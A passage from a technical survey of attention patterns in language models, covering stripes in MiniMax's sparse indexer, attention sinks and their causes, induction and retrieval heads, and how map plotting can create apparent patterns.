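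Rotary encoding is the obvious candidate explanation, provided the indexer uses it. Lai and colleagues' formula for the indexer has no rotation in it, but neither does their formula for the main attention, which does have rotary components, so the omission doesn't show that the indexer lacks it. In the released model, MiniMax-M3, both the index queries and the shared index key get partial rotary encoding, as in the main attention, according to the code reference for NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.minimax_m3_vl.layers*. The default configuration in Hugging Face's *MiniMax-M3-VL* rotates 64 of the 128 components, in 32 pairs. The indexer behind the maps probably works the same way, but this isn't certain, because the released model has 60 layers and the one in Lai and colleagues' main experiments has 41.

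With such an indexer, nearly identical index queries and keys would produce preferred distances, as they do in a slash head. But the indexer scores each block by its best token. A pair with a period shorter than 128 tokens comes close to its peak somewhere in every full block, so by itself it raises the scores of all full blocks about equally. Stripes would have to come from slower pairs, or from several fast pairs that peak together at only a few distances.

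The layout of the inputs could produce stripes even if the indexer doesn't select blocks by distance. Lai and colleagues trained the model on images and video as well as text. If every frame of a video takes up the same number of tokens, the same spot in the previous frame is always the same distance back. The same is true of the pixel one row up in the images of Child and colleagues. An indexer that selects blocks with similar content would then select them at regular distances. Tables and logs with entries of equal length would have a similar effect.

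The stripes may also be an artifact of averaging over too few inputs. If a document repeats a long passage after 6,000 tokens, an indexer that matches similar text will produce a stripe 6,000 tokens from the diagonal. That stripe would still appear in an average over ten documents, at a tenth of its strength, and would look like a general property of the model.

The explanations make different predictions:

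| Explanation | Random tokens | Different texts in plain prose | Video with larger frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | same stripes | same stripes | same stripes |
| Layout of the inputs | no stripes | no stripes | stripes at longer distances |
| Averaging over few inputs | no stripes | different stripes | different stripes |

Running the model on random tokens would distinguish rotary encoding from the other two explanations, and distinguishing between those two would require a second set of real inputs. Lai and colleagues report no such tests, so the cause of the stripes remains unknown. MiniMax has published M3's weights, so anyone with the necessary hardware could run these tests.

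An indexer has to fill its budget even when no block is relevant, so on random tokens a slight preference for some distance could decide the selection because no block is relevant enough to outweigh it. Stripes on random tokens would show that the indexer can select by distance, but only a comparison with its selection rates on real text would show how much it does so in normal use. If the stripes disappeared, it would still be necessary to check that the index queries and keys are as similar on random tokens as on real text, because the unusual input might have reduced the similarity that produces a slash.

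A stricter test of the rotary explanation would be to predict the stripes before looking at the map. One would average a group's index queries and the shared index keys before rotation, put the averages into the sum of cosines, and take the highest value in each block. If rotary encoding is responsible, the peaks should fall on that group's stripes and not on those of the other groups. A match would mean that the stripes are a coarse version of a known pattern. It would not explain why the groups differ, though the division of labour that Yüksel and colleagues observed is one possible reason.

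It is also unclear whether the stripes help the model. Lai and colleagues compared their design with one that has the same budget but always reads the first block and a window of recent tokens. The fixed design was worse at predicting text from agent tasks throughout training, so selecting distant blocks is useful overall. But the comparison covers every distant block the indexer selects, and the blocks on the stripes may contribute little of the benefit.

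## Attention to the first token and to punctuation

Besides the stripes, the selection maps of MiniMax's model show a solid column at the left edge, because nearly every query selects the start of the text. The weight maps of dense models have the same column, because many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Some heads also attend heavily to full stops and line breaks. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in 2023, in their work on StreamingLLM, a method for generating very long texts with limited memory. StreamingLLM discards most old tokens but keeps the first few and a window of recent ones.

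The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1, so a head cannot give every token a low weight, even when no token is relevant. It can instead put the surplus on a token whose value vector is close to zero, where it has little effect on the output.

### How a large weight can have a small effect

Suppose "it" in the sentence about the cup reads from three tokens with two-component value vectors: (0.01, −0.01) for "The", (1, 0.5) for "cup" and (−0.5, 1) for "fell".

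| Case | The | cup | fell | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" serves as a sink | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | (0.049, 0.061) |
| Same weights, value of "The" set to zero | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | (0.040, 0.070) |
| "The" removed and the weights rescaled | – | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.400, 0.700) |

The first token, "The", receives nine tenths of the attention but contributes almost nothing to the output. Removing it from the softmax makes the output about ten times as large. Dropping the first token from a model's memory would therefore make the outputs of many heads much larger, which is a good reason to keep that token.

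Real models resemble the example. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of value vectors in several models with ordinary attention. They found that the first token's value vector had a length close to zero compared with those of later tokens. Setting it to exactly zero barely reduced performance.

### The sink as a gate

If the first token's value is treated as zero, the head's output is

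$$o_t\approx(1-\alpha_{t,1})\sum_{i\ge 2}\tilde\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \tilde\alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\alpha_{t,i}}{1-\alpha_{t,1}}$$

The sum is what the head would have written without the sink, and $1-\alpha_{t,1}$ scales it up or down. In the example this factor is 0.1. Fu and colleagues call it an implicit gate and show that it can be written as

$$1-\alpha_{t,1}=\sigma\Big(\ln\sum_{i\ge 2}e^{s_{t,i}}-s_{t,1}\Big)$$

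where $s_{t,i}$ is the score before softmax and $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in the gates of sparse post-training. The gate opens when the other tokens match the query well enough to outweigh the first one. If the score for "cup" rose by 3, for instance, the gate would open from 0.1 to 0.58.

The average of this gate over many tokens indicates how active a head is. Fu and colleagues computed it for Llama-3.1-8B and found that some heads were consistently active while many were nearly shut. When searching for patterns, it helps to record the gate alongside the rescaled weights $\tilde\alpha$, because the rescaled weights make a faint pattern visible and the gate shows roughly how much of it reaches the output.

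Sinks can be written algebraically as gates. Better evidence that they serve this purpose comes from giving a model a real gate and checking whether the sinks disappear. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has such a gate, which multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's vector. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with several kinds of gate, using 100 billion tokens for each model. They report the sink ratio, a measure of how many heads concentrate their attention on a sink, and perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss.

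| Gate | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per head, computed from the current vector | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One per output component, computed from the current vector | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One shared by all heads, computed from the current vector | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| One per head, fixed after training | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Computed from the position alone | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Computed from the token's embedding alone | 31.1% | 10.0 |

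The sinks nearly vanished only when the gate could respond to the context and differ between heads. A fixed gate had little effect. This is strong evidence for the gate explanation because the intervention took place during training and barely changed prediction quality.

Attention maps from gated models need to be read with different care, because a head's softmax rows still sum to 1 when its gate is shut. The map could show a clear pattern even though the head's output never reaches the rest of the network.

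Sun and colleagues also found that sinks depend on the context lengths a model trains on. When they computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell from 46 to 13 percent, and with positions 2,048 to 4,096 it fell to 1.2 percent. Changing the maximum length had little effect as long as short contexts remained. They conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough to predict the next one. This fits their observation that sink heads otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens.

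### How the first token gets a distinctive key

A head can use the first token as a sink only if that token's key scores high against almost any query. Sun and colleagues traced how this happens in the Llama and Qwen models.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its output in each early attention layer is a fixed linear function of its own vector. This moves the vector towards a particular direction, and an early feed-forward layer amplifies the part of the vector along that direction, roughly in proportion to its square. In Llama 2 7B, this amplification happens in the second of 32 layers. A few components of the vector, which researchers call massive activations, grow into the thousands and stay there until a layer near the end cancels them.

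Before each attention layer, the model normalises every vector by dividing it by its length and multiplying by a constant. With four components the constant is 2, so (1000, 2, −1, 3) becomes about (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006), and (1000, −5, 4, 1) becomes about (2, −0.010, 0.008, 0.002). The results are nearly the same, although the smaller components were quite different. Keys computed from such vectors hardly vary between texts and occupy only one or two dimensions. In heads whose queries lie closer to these keys than to the others, the first token becomes a sink.

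Which word comes first hardly matters. In seven models, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks are the main exceptions, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves whatever precedes them. They therefore go through nearly the same fixed transformation as a first token and end up with nearly the same key. This makes attention to punctuation weak evidence that a head is tracking sentence boundaries, and an investigator should check whether the key at the full stop resembles the one at the first token.

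The sink ratio also rose with head dimension, the number of components in each query and key. With 32 heads, it went from 4.1 percent at dimension 8 to 46.0 percent at dimension 128. Sun and colleagues suggest that larger heads have more room to separate the sink's key from the others. Larger heads also make a better model, and better-trained models tend to have more sinks, so model quality could explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. A model with 512 heads of dimension 8 reached a perplexity of 10.7 with a sink ratio of 11.0 percent, while a model with ordinary heads and a lower learning rate reached the same perplexity with a ratio of 31.8 percent.

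Models do not need massive activations to form attention sinks. Sun and colleagues replaced the normalisation with a function that acts on each component separately, which reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 153. The sink ratio rose to 61.0 percent, and the model still used the first token. Common models thus produce sinks through massive activations, but models can learn to produce them another way when these activations are suppressed.

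### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has a route of its own. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it in the version with 124 million parameters, which is also the size that Draye and colleagues retrained. GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b$ to every query, so the score between query $i$ and key $j$ has two parts:

$$(q_i+b)\cdot k_j=q_i\cdot k_j+b\cdot k_j$$

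The second part is the same for every query, so a key that points in the direction of $b$ attracts attention from the whole text. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with a few very large components. Later key matrices map these components onto the direction of the bias, which raises the first token's score in most heads.

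Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. The table gives the average attention in the deeper layers from tokens in the second half of a passage to the first position. Uniform attention would give 0.034.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
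| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the large components | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns | 0.563 |

The controls make this account convincing. The sink remains when the word is erased but disappears when the word's position signal is changed. It also depends on the three columns specified in the theory, while three random columns have no effect. Skipping every feed-forward layer is weaker evidence because it disrupts far more than the sink. The account is also incomplete. Without the query bias, 45 percent of the attention remains, so other parts of the score must also increase attention to the first token.

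### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The gate explanation is about what a sink does for a model, and the work on keys and circuits is about how the model produces one, so they can all be true. In all of these accounts, the word in first place is nearly irrelevant and the first position gets an unusual key. The mechanism differs between models. Llama has sinks even though it has no query bias and adds no position vectors, and Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that for each part of the GPT-2 circuit, some other architecture forms sinks without it. A method that removes the sink from GPT-2 may therefore have no effect on another model.

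Researchers disagree about whether sinks do harm. Fu and colleagues argue that queries have to cluster near the first token's key, which leaves less room to distinguish the other tokens and makes retrieval from long texts less precise. Their evidence is two-dimensional projections of queries and keys from different models, which also differ in many other ways. Sun and colleagues removed most sinks without improving perplexity by more than 0.1, and they found that the sink ratio tended to be higher in better-trained models (for example, 63.3 percent after 200 billion training tokens). These results do not refute Fu and colleagues' argument, because perplexity on ordinary text is a poor measure of retrieval over long distances.

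Findings also conflict on the learnable sink, which OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use. Each head has a learned number that enters the softmax like the score of an extra token with no value vector. DeepSeek-V4's learned constant in the softmax denominator is the same device. Fu and colleagues describe it as eliminating the first-token sink, and their maps of models that have it show no such sink. In Lai and colleagues' pilot model, the learned number absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

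The gate experiments suggest a reason. The learned constant is the same for every query, so the query can shut the gate only by matching all the real tokens poorly. With a sink on the first token, the query can also raise $s_{t,1}$ directly, which makes the gate more flexible. The fixed gates of Sun and colleagues also failed to replace sinks, but those gates did not respond to the context at all, whereas a learnable sink responds indirectly. Neither group tested this explanation. It is safer for anyone studying DeepSeek-V4 to measure attention to the first entry than to assume that the learned constant has removed it.

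### The first block in MiniMax's model

Early versions of MiniMax's design included the first block in every selection. Lai and colleagues later removed this rule, along with a compulsory window of nearby tokens, and scores for reasoning and code hardly changed. The indexer still selected the first block in all layers and heads. The main attention also used it, with all eight sampled heads in layers 4 and 24 putting a substantial share of their weight on the first token.

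So the column at the left edge is not forced by the design, unlike the one in Native Sparse Attention. But the indexer is trained to match the main attention, which is dense during the warm-up, so it will learn to select any sink that the heads have already developed. The selection map and the weight map therefore count as a single piece of evidence, and the remaining question is why the main attention has a sink.

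The first block takes up one of the 15 free places in a query's budget. A learnable sink could in principle have made that place available for other text, but Lai and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve perplexity on agent tasks and left it out of the final design.

### Why the sink disappears after sparse post-training

Sparse post-training, by contrast, largely removes attention to the first token in later layers. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a paper on the same retraining method, compared dense and retrained GPT-2 on 64-token passages. In the dense model, the share of attention on the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the retrained model, this attention is mainly in the first three layers, then drops sharply to about zero from layer 5 onwards (counting from 0). The remaining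 attention is in the layers where the dense model's sink is weakest, so it may serve a different purpose.

The difference from MiniMax probably comes from how each model treats the remaining attention weights when an edge is removed. MiniMax's main attention applies softmax to the selected tokens only, so their weights always sum to 1. Without the first block, a head that had relied on the sink would produce an output ten times too large, as in the third row of the table about "it". The retrained model does not rescale the weights when a gate shuts, so removing the edge to the first token barely changes the output, as in the second row.

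The penalty on edges discourages attention sinks, because a full sink needs an edge from every query. On a 64-token input, that is 64 edges per head, while the retrained heads keep about 4.6 on average. MiniMax's training has no such penalty.

The gate and the softmax use the same dot product, so if the gate is mostly shut for the first token, that token's score must also be low. Retraining must therefore have changed the queries or keys that produced the sink, rather than just shutting the gate on an unchanged sink.

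The surplus attention can go to all the shut tokens, because they still count in the softmax denominator. Suppose one open token has a dot product of 8 and 60 shut tokens have −5 each. After the usual division by 8, the open token gets a weight of only 0.08, and the other 92 percent has no effect on the output. If the shut tokens had −40 instead, the open token would get 0.87. A retrained head can therefore control the strength of its output without a sink, and an open edge in its map may still contribute very little to the output.

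Neither Lai and colleagues nor Draye and colleagues tested this explanation, so it is an inference. The two models also differ in size, position encoding, training data and input length. The gated models support the general idea, since their sinks faded once each head had another way to turn off its output. But these models also show that rows can sum to 1 without producing a sink, and the learnable sink shows that letting rows sum to less than 1 does not reliably remove sinks. The lack of a sum-to-1 constraint probably matters in GPT-2 because the model also has context-dependent gates and a penalty that discourages sinks.

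To separate these causes, one could repeat the retraining with the same penalty but rescale the open weights to sum to 1 in every row that has any. If the sink returned, the lack of rescaling would explain its disappearance. If it didn't, the penalty would be enough to remove it. A quicker check is to compute $b\cdot k_1$, the bias term from the GPT-2 circuit, before and after retraining. If the sink disappeared because retraining dismantled that circuit, $b\cdot k_1$ should exceed the corresponding terms at other positions by much less than before.

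### Sinks and the coverage of an indexer

Sinks also inflate measures of how well an indexer works. In *LISA*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted two dense reasoning models based on Qwen2.5 to a mixture of linear and sparse attention. In the converted layers, an indexer selects 256 tokens for each query. Each of its heads learns to imitate the combined attention of four heads in the original model, so it should learn to select any sink those heads have, whatever the text is about. If punctuation marks act as sinks, the indexer should learn to select them too, and their selection would not show that the model needed their content.

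Zhao and colleagues report that the selected tokens covered 80 percent of the original model's attention, compared with 86 percent for the best possible choice of 256 tokens. The result is less impressive if much of that attention went to sinks. If the first token alone took half and the indexer selected it, the other selected tokens would cover 30 of the remaining 50 points, or 60 percent, compared with 72 percent for the best possible choice. The recall figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 have the same weakness, because a sink counts in both the selection and the ideal it is compared with. Coverage measured without sinks would better show how well an indexer finds the tokens whose content a head uses.

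## Attention that depends on content

Slashes and attention sinks stay in place when the words of a text change, but other heads attend to tokens based on their content. The best understood of these are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "fox tin" occurred earlier in a text and "fox" comes up again, an induction head makes "tin" more likely as the next token. It depends on the output of another head in an earlier layer, but its own attention map doesn't show this.

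### Two heads and a repeated sequence

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism as a pair of heads in different layers. Suppose the input is "fox tin map jar fox tin map jar", with one token per word. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head (a slash at distance 1) copies information about each token's predecessor into the token's vector, so the vector at the first "tin" records that it follows "fox". In the later layer, the induction head computes its keys from this information and its queries from the current tokens. At the second "fox", the query matches the key at the first "tin", so the head attends there and copies "tin" to the output.

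| Position | Token | Previous-token head attends to | Mark at this position | Induction head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | itself | none | no match |
| 2 | tin | fox (1) | after fox | no match |
| 3 | map | tin (2) | after tin | no match |
| 4 | jar | map (3) | after map | no match |
| 5 | fox | jar (4) | after jar | tin (2) |
| 6 | tin | fox (5) | after fox | map (3) |
| 7 | map | tin (6) | after tin | jar (4) |
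| 8 | jar | map (7) | after map | fox (5) |

If a match scores 5 and every other token scores 0, softmax gives the first "tin" 97 percent of the attention at the second "fox". Nothing matches in the first half of the input, so the attention has to go elsewhere, for instance to a sink. A one-layer model can't use this mechanism because it has no earlier layer to make the marks. Olsson and colleagues report induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

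### What the two maps leave out

The previous-token head's map has a line at distance 1 from top to bottom. The induction head's map has a line only in the second half, at distance 3, one less than the length of the repeated block. On this input, the induction line looks almost the same as a slash. The nine copying heads in the retrained GPT-2 of Draye and colleagues also attend at a fixed distance on their prompts. Repeating a block of six words instead of four distinguishes an induction head from a slash, because the induction line moves to distance 5 while the slash stays at distance 3. On random tokens without repetition, only the slash remains.

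Neither map shows how the two heads are connected. The induction head attends from the second "fox" to the first "tin", but these words have nothing in common, and no cell in either map links the second "fox" to the first. The map therefore shows where the head reads but not why that key matched. The same pattern could also arise if an early head attended from the second "fox" to the first and copied its position, and a later head then attended one place further on. Distinguishing the two mechanisms requires an intervention, such as disrupting the previous-token head to see whether the induction line fades.

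The map also can't show what the head does with the token it reads. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.
- Copying means that the head's output raises the model's score for the attended token as the next token.

The attention map shows prefix matching but not copying, since a head could attend to "tin" and make the model less likely to predict it. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be relying on word pairs memorised from its training data.

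In a sparse model, the repeated sequence must also be longer than the selection budget. Otherwise, the test covers the main attention but not the indexer. With a repeated sequence of 4,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2, the token to copy is 3,999 places back, and the heads in a layer can read it only if that layer's indexer selects it.

### How much induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads, including versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning. They define in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text, and measure it by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. Across 34 models, they found that induction heads form early in training, at the same point that in-context learning improves sharply. Architectural changes that shifted one also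 shifted the other.

Removing induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers greatly reduced in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues call strong, causal evidence. For large models, they had mostly correlations, which could have another cause because many abilities develop during the same period of training.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds interventions in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to predict artificial token sequences whose structure they could learn only from the prompt. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance. The largest stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. This is good evidence that the models rely on induction heads for these sequences.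 In ordinary text, however, a word such as "New" can precede "York" in one sentence and "Orleans" in another, so matching a single token does not determine which continuation to copy.

Induction heads can emerge in training without anyone designing them. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task. They prove that training moves its weights within only 19 dimensions, and they found in experiments that 3 of these account for the emergence of the induction head. The time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. These results cover the simplified model, and it is uncertain how well the growth rate carries over to a large one.

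### Retrieval heads and their score

An induction head reads a token because of what came before it. A retrieval head reads a passage because the current question calls for it, often from tens of thousands of tokens away. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified such heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only this sentence answers. They defined the retrieval score of head $h$ as

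$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that the head copies. A head copies a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token, the token lies in the needle, and the model generates the same token at that step. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. About 3 to 6 percent of heads reached this threshold, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. The correlation between the scores of a base model and versions of it that were trained further was above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between model families.

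The score combines where a head attends with what the model writes, so it can't show that the head caused the output. To test for causation, Wu and colleagues masked the top 50 retrieval heads, and needle scores fell below 50 in all the models. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores much less. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token, so a bright left-hand column in a retrieval head's map can mean that retrieval has failed.

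The score also misses any head that helps without copying. For example, if a text gives a date in words and the model writes it in numerals, the score does not count the head that attended to the date. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still adopts the same definition as a starting point for improving long-context models.

### Whether the active heads change from token to token

An average over 600 tests can hide changes within a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same copying condition separately to each generated token. The needle contained a random identifier, so a model could not have learned the answer in training. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 were active per token, and 238 were active at least once. The sets of active heads at consecutive tokens had a Jaccard index of 0.28, so they shared roughly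 44 percent of their heads.

Lin and colleagues then compared the active heads with a fixed set of the 20 heads that retrieve most often on average. The Jaccard index between the two sets was 0.35, and it dropped as they enlarged the fixed set to 50 and 100 heads. They conclude that even a larger fixed set misses most of the active heads.

This does not follow, because the index has to fall once the fixed set is much larger than the number of active heads. With 13 active heads and a fixed set of 100, it can't exceed 0.13 even if the set contains all 13. Multiplying the index by the size of the fixed set gives a lower bound on the number of active heads in it, because the two sets together contain at least as many heads as the fixed set alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results are as follows:

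| Size of the fixed set | Jaccard index | Active heads in the set, at least | Share of the 12.97 active heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3512 | 7.0 | 54% |
| 50 | 0.2106 | 10.5 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.1236 | 12.4 | 95% |

In the other four models, a fixed set of 100 heads contains at least 89 percent of the active heads by the same calculation. This assumes that the averages cover the same tokens. The active heads change, but nearly all of them come from a fixed minority of each model's heads.

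The masking experiment supports a narrower claim than the one Lin and colleagues draw from it. They ran each step once to identify the active heads and again with those heads masked. Retrieval collapsed, while masking an equal average number of fixed or random heads did less harm. The model evidently depends on the heads that are reading the answer at that step. But the comparison favours the active set, which changes between steps and so includes many more different heads over a whole answer. The active set also contains, by definition, every head whose strongest edge points to the right token.

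Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, did something close to the reverse experiment. They kept long-range attention in a fixed set of heads and took it away from the rest. To choose the set, they placed the same passage near the beginning and the end of a long document and measured how much attention goes from the later copy to the earlier one:

$$R_h=\frac{1}{|N_{\text{post}}|}\sum_{t\in N_{\text{post}}}\ \sum_{j\in N_{\text{pre}}}A_h(t,j)$$

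$N_{\text{pre}}$ and $N_{\text{post}}$ are the positions of the earlier and later copies, and $A_h(t,j)$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$. In two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one for code and one for reasoning, few heads scored highly, and nearly all of these were in the second half of the layers. The scores hardly changed between documents.

For the code model, Zhou and colleagues left the 210 highest-scoring of 1,536 heads unrestricted and limited the others to the first four tokens and a window of 8,192. After brief training, the model averaged 85.5 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 for the dense original. The training may have repaired some damage, but RazorAttention, an existing training-free method, reached 85.1 with the same proportion of retrieval heads. The number of heads kept matters more. When Zhou and colleagues kept only 10 percent, a mathematics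 score dropped from 88.2 to 79.3, while keeping 30 percent gave no clear improvement over their usual setting.

| | Lin and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five, with up to 13 billion parameters | two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| When they score a head | at each generated token | while the model reads a repeated passage |
| What counts | highest weight on the needle token that the model generates | all attention from the later copy to the earlier one |
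| Averaging | none | over the whole passage |
| Finding | active heads change between tokens | the same few heads score highly in different documents |

The findings are compatible because an average over a passage hides changes from one token to the next, and such changes can occur within a stable set. Wu and colleagues had already seen signs of both stability and change in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, where 12 heads were active in every test while weaker heads responded only to parts of the needle, such as "eating a sandwich".

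Researchers still disagree about whether a fixed set of heads is good enough in practice. Lin and colleagues used five heads to pick out relevant passages for question answering. Choosing the five anew at each step gave better answers than a fixed five in four of their five models and worse answers in the fifth. The gain was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, where the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) rose from 0.51 to 0.56. But five heads is a severe restriction, so the result doesn't count against a fixed set of 210. The studies have no model in common, so the obvious next step is to compute both scores in one model.

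Even a stable retrieval head varies a lot in which tokens it attends to. For one input of 64,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues found that a head in layer 43 needed only 21 tokens to cover 90 percent of its attention, while a head in layer 24 needed 24,621. During generation, their converted model lets each retrieval head select as many tokens as it needs to cover about 90 percent. Wu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that retrieval might require full attention. The newer result makes it more likely that a retrieval head needs access to the whole text but can skip most of it at each step.

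### Word pieces and question marks

Retrieval heads stand out because they put so much weight on a distant passage. Quieter roles are harder to see in a softmax map. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, looked for such roles in translation models that use entmax, which can give exact zeros. Each head learns its own value of the parameter $\alpha$ in

$$p_i=\max\big((\alpha-1)z_i-\tau,\,0\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

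where $z_i$ and $\tau$ are the score and threshold from sparsemax, the case $\alpha=2$. Values near 1 are close to softmax. The models translated about as well as softmax models in all four language pairs. Correia and colleagues examined the English–German model closely, mainly its encoder, which reads the source sentence and lets tokens attend in both directions.

One head in the encoder's first layer had an $\alpha$ of 1.91, close to sparsemax. It usually attends only to the current token, but when a word is split into pieces, the head spreads its attention over two or three neighbouring pieces of that word. It does the same for hyphenated words. For example, it would combine the tokens "un", "happi" and "ness" and give no weight to the rest of the sentence.

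To compare models, Correia and colleagues scored each head by the highest attention that any token in such a group gives to the rest of the group. Two heads in the adaptive model averaged 88.5 and 89.8 percent, while no head in the softmax model exceeded 80 percent. The difference is moderate, so the softmax model may well have a less concentrated version of the same head.

When the current token is a question word, another head gives an average of 99.5 percent of its attention to the question mark at the end of the sentence. It can do this only because the encoder can attend to later tokens. Previous research on sinks suggests that the head might attend to any final punctuation mark. Correia and colleagues show only one counterexample, a statement containing "what" in which the head doesn't attend strongly to the last token.

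This head could have been found without exact zeros. Its $\alpha$ was 1.05, close to softmax, and the softmax model has a similar head that puts 98.5 percent of its weight on the question mark. Heads that attend to the previous token could also have been found without zeros, since their median weight on that token rose only from 93.5 percent with softmax to 95.9 percent. Zeros and learned values of $\alpha$ helped most with the word-piece head, because its unusually high $\alpha$ was a reason to inspect it.

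The number of nonzero weights can also change with the text. Correia and colleagues show a head with an $\alpha$ of 1.33 that spreads its attention more widely in one sentence than in another of similar length. The narrower case involves the phrase "a sexually transmitted disease". They suggest that wider attention may indicate ambiguity.

The maps show directly which tokens exchange information within each of these heads, but the roles assigned to the heads are interpretations. Correia and colleagues argue that the word-piece head helps later layers by combining the parts of a word, but they did not remove the head to see whether translation suffers. Other heads might also combine these parts, or later layers might make little use of the result.

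### The line that holds the answer

In a model with an indexer, content can affect what the heads are allowed to read, before the heads assign any weights. Zan and colleagues examined this in a case study of LongCat Sparse Attention. Their input, from RULER, has 78 lines that each pair a random key with a random value, followed by a question about one of the keys. All the lines have the same format, so the indexer can't identify the right one by its style.

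They measured what proportion of each line's tokens the indexer selected for the question's tokens, excluding lines already covered by the window of recent tokens. The indexer selected 58 percent of the tokens in the line with the answer, compared with an average of 22 percent across lines. Within that line, it favoured the key, the value and the connecting "is:" over the surrounding words.

The budget largely explains the average of 22 percent. Of the 2,048 tokens that each query may read, 16 come from the start of the text and 1,024 from the recent window, which leaves 1,008 for the indexer to choose. The input has about 6,000 tokens, so the indexer chooses from roughly 5,000, and a random choice would select about 20 percent of them. The indexer clearly favors the answer line, which it selects at nearly three times that rate. But with an input of 128,000 tokens, it could select less than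 1 percent of the remaining text and would be much more likely to miss a line.

These selection rates come from one input and one selection map, which layers 26 and 27 share. The question has 88 tokens, but their selections probably overlap too much to count as 88 independent observations. One control would be to leave the lines unchanged and ask about a different key. If the preference moved to that key's line, it would have to come from the question, not from a peculiarity of the original line.

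Selection only makes a token available, so Zan and colleagues also plotted the attention weights. The question's tokens gave high weights to the key and value in the answer line. Across the four layers they examined, the selected tokens received about 95 to 98 percent of the attention that the dense calculation would assign. Sinks may inflate this figure too. Together, the two maps show that the answer was available and that heads attended to it, but not that the model took its answer from there. Testing that would require blocking those edges and checking the output.

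A planted fact is also unusually easy to select. The question repeats the key exactly, so an indexer could find it largely by matching identical strings. The answer is in one place, whereas other queries need information from all over a text. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a retrieval head reading the word "Galápagos" in a long passage needed about 8,000 tokens to cover 90 percent of its attention, and its top 4,000 covered only about 75 percent. In a needle test, two tokens covered 96.6 percent.

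A harder test would describe the key instead of repeating it. For example, the text could give a fact about Shakespeare, and the question could ask about the author of *Hamlet*. If the indexer still selected the right line, string matching could not explain the selection.

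## Patterns produced by the plot, the architecture or the training loss

The most conspicuous feature of the selection maps that Zan and colleagues made for the key-value task is a wide bright band along the diagonal. Every query in that model has to read the last 1,024 tokens, so the band appears regardless of the text or the question. Many other regular shapes in attention maps can similarly be explained by the plotting software, the selection rules, or the loss that trained the indexer.

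### Shrinking the map

In a 512-pixel-wide figure of an 8,192-token attention map, each pixel covers 16 rows and 16 columns, or 256 cells. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token at every position, the pattern's appearance depends on how the plotting program combines the cells behind each pixel into one number.

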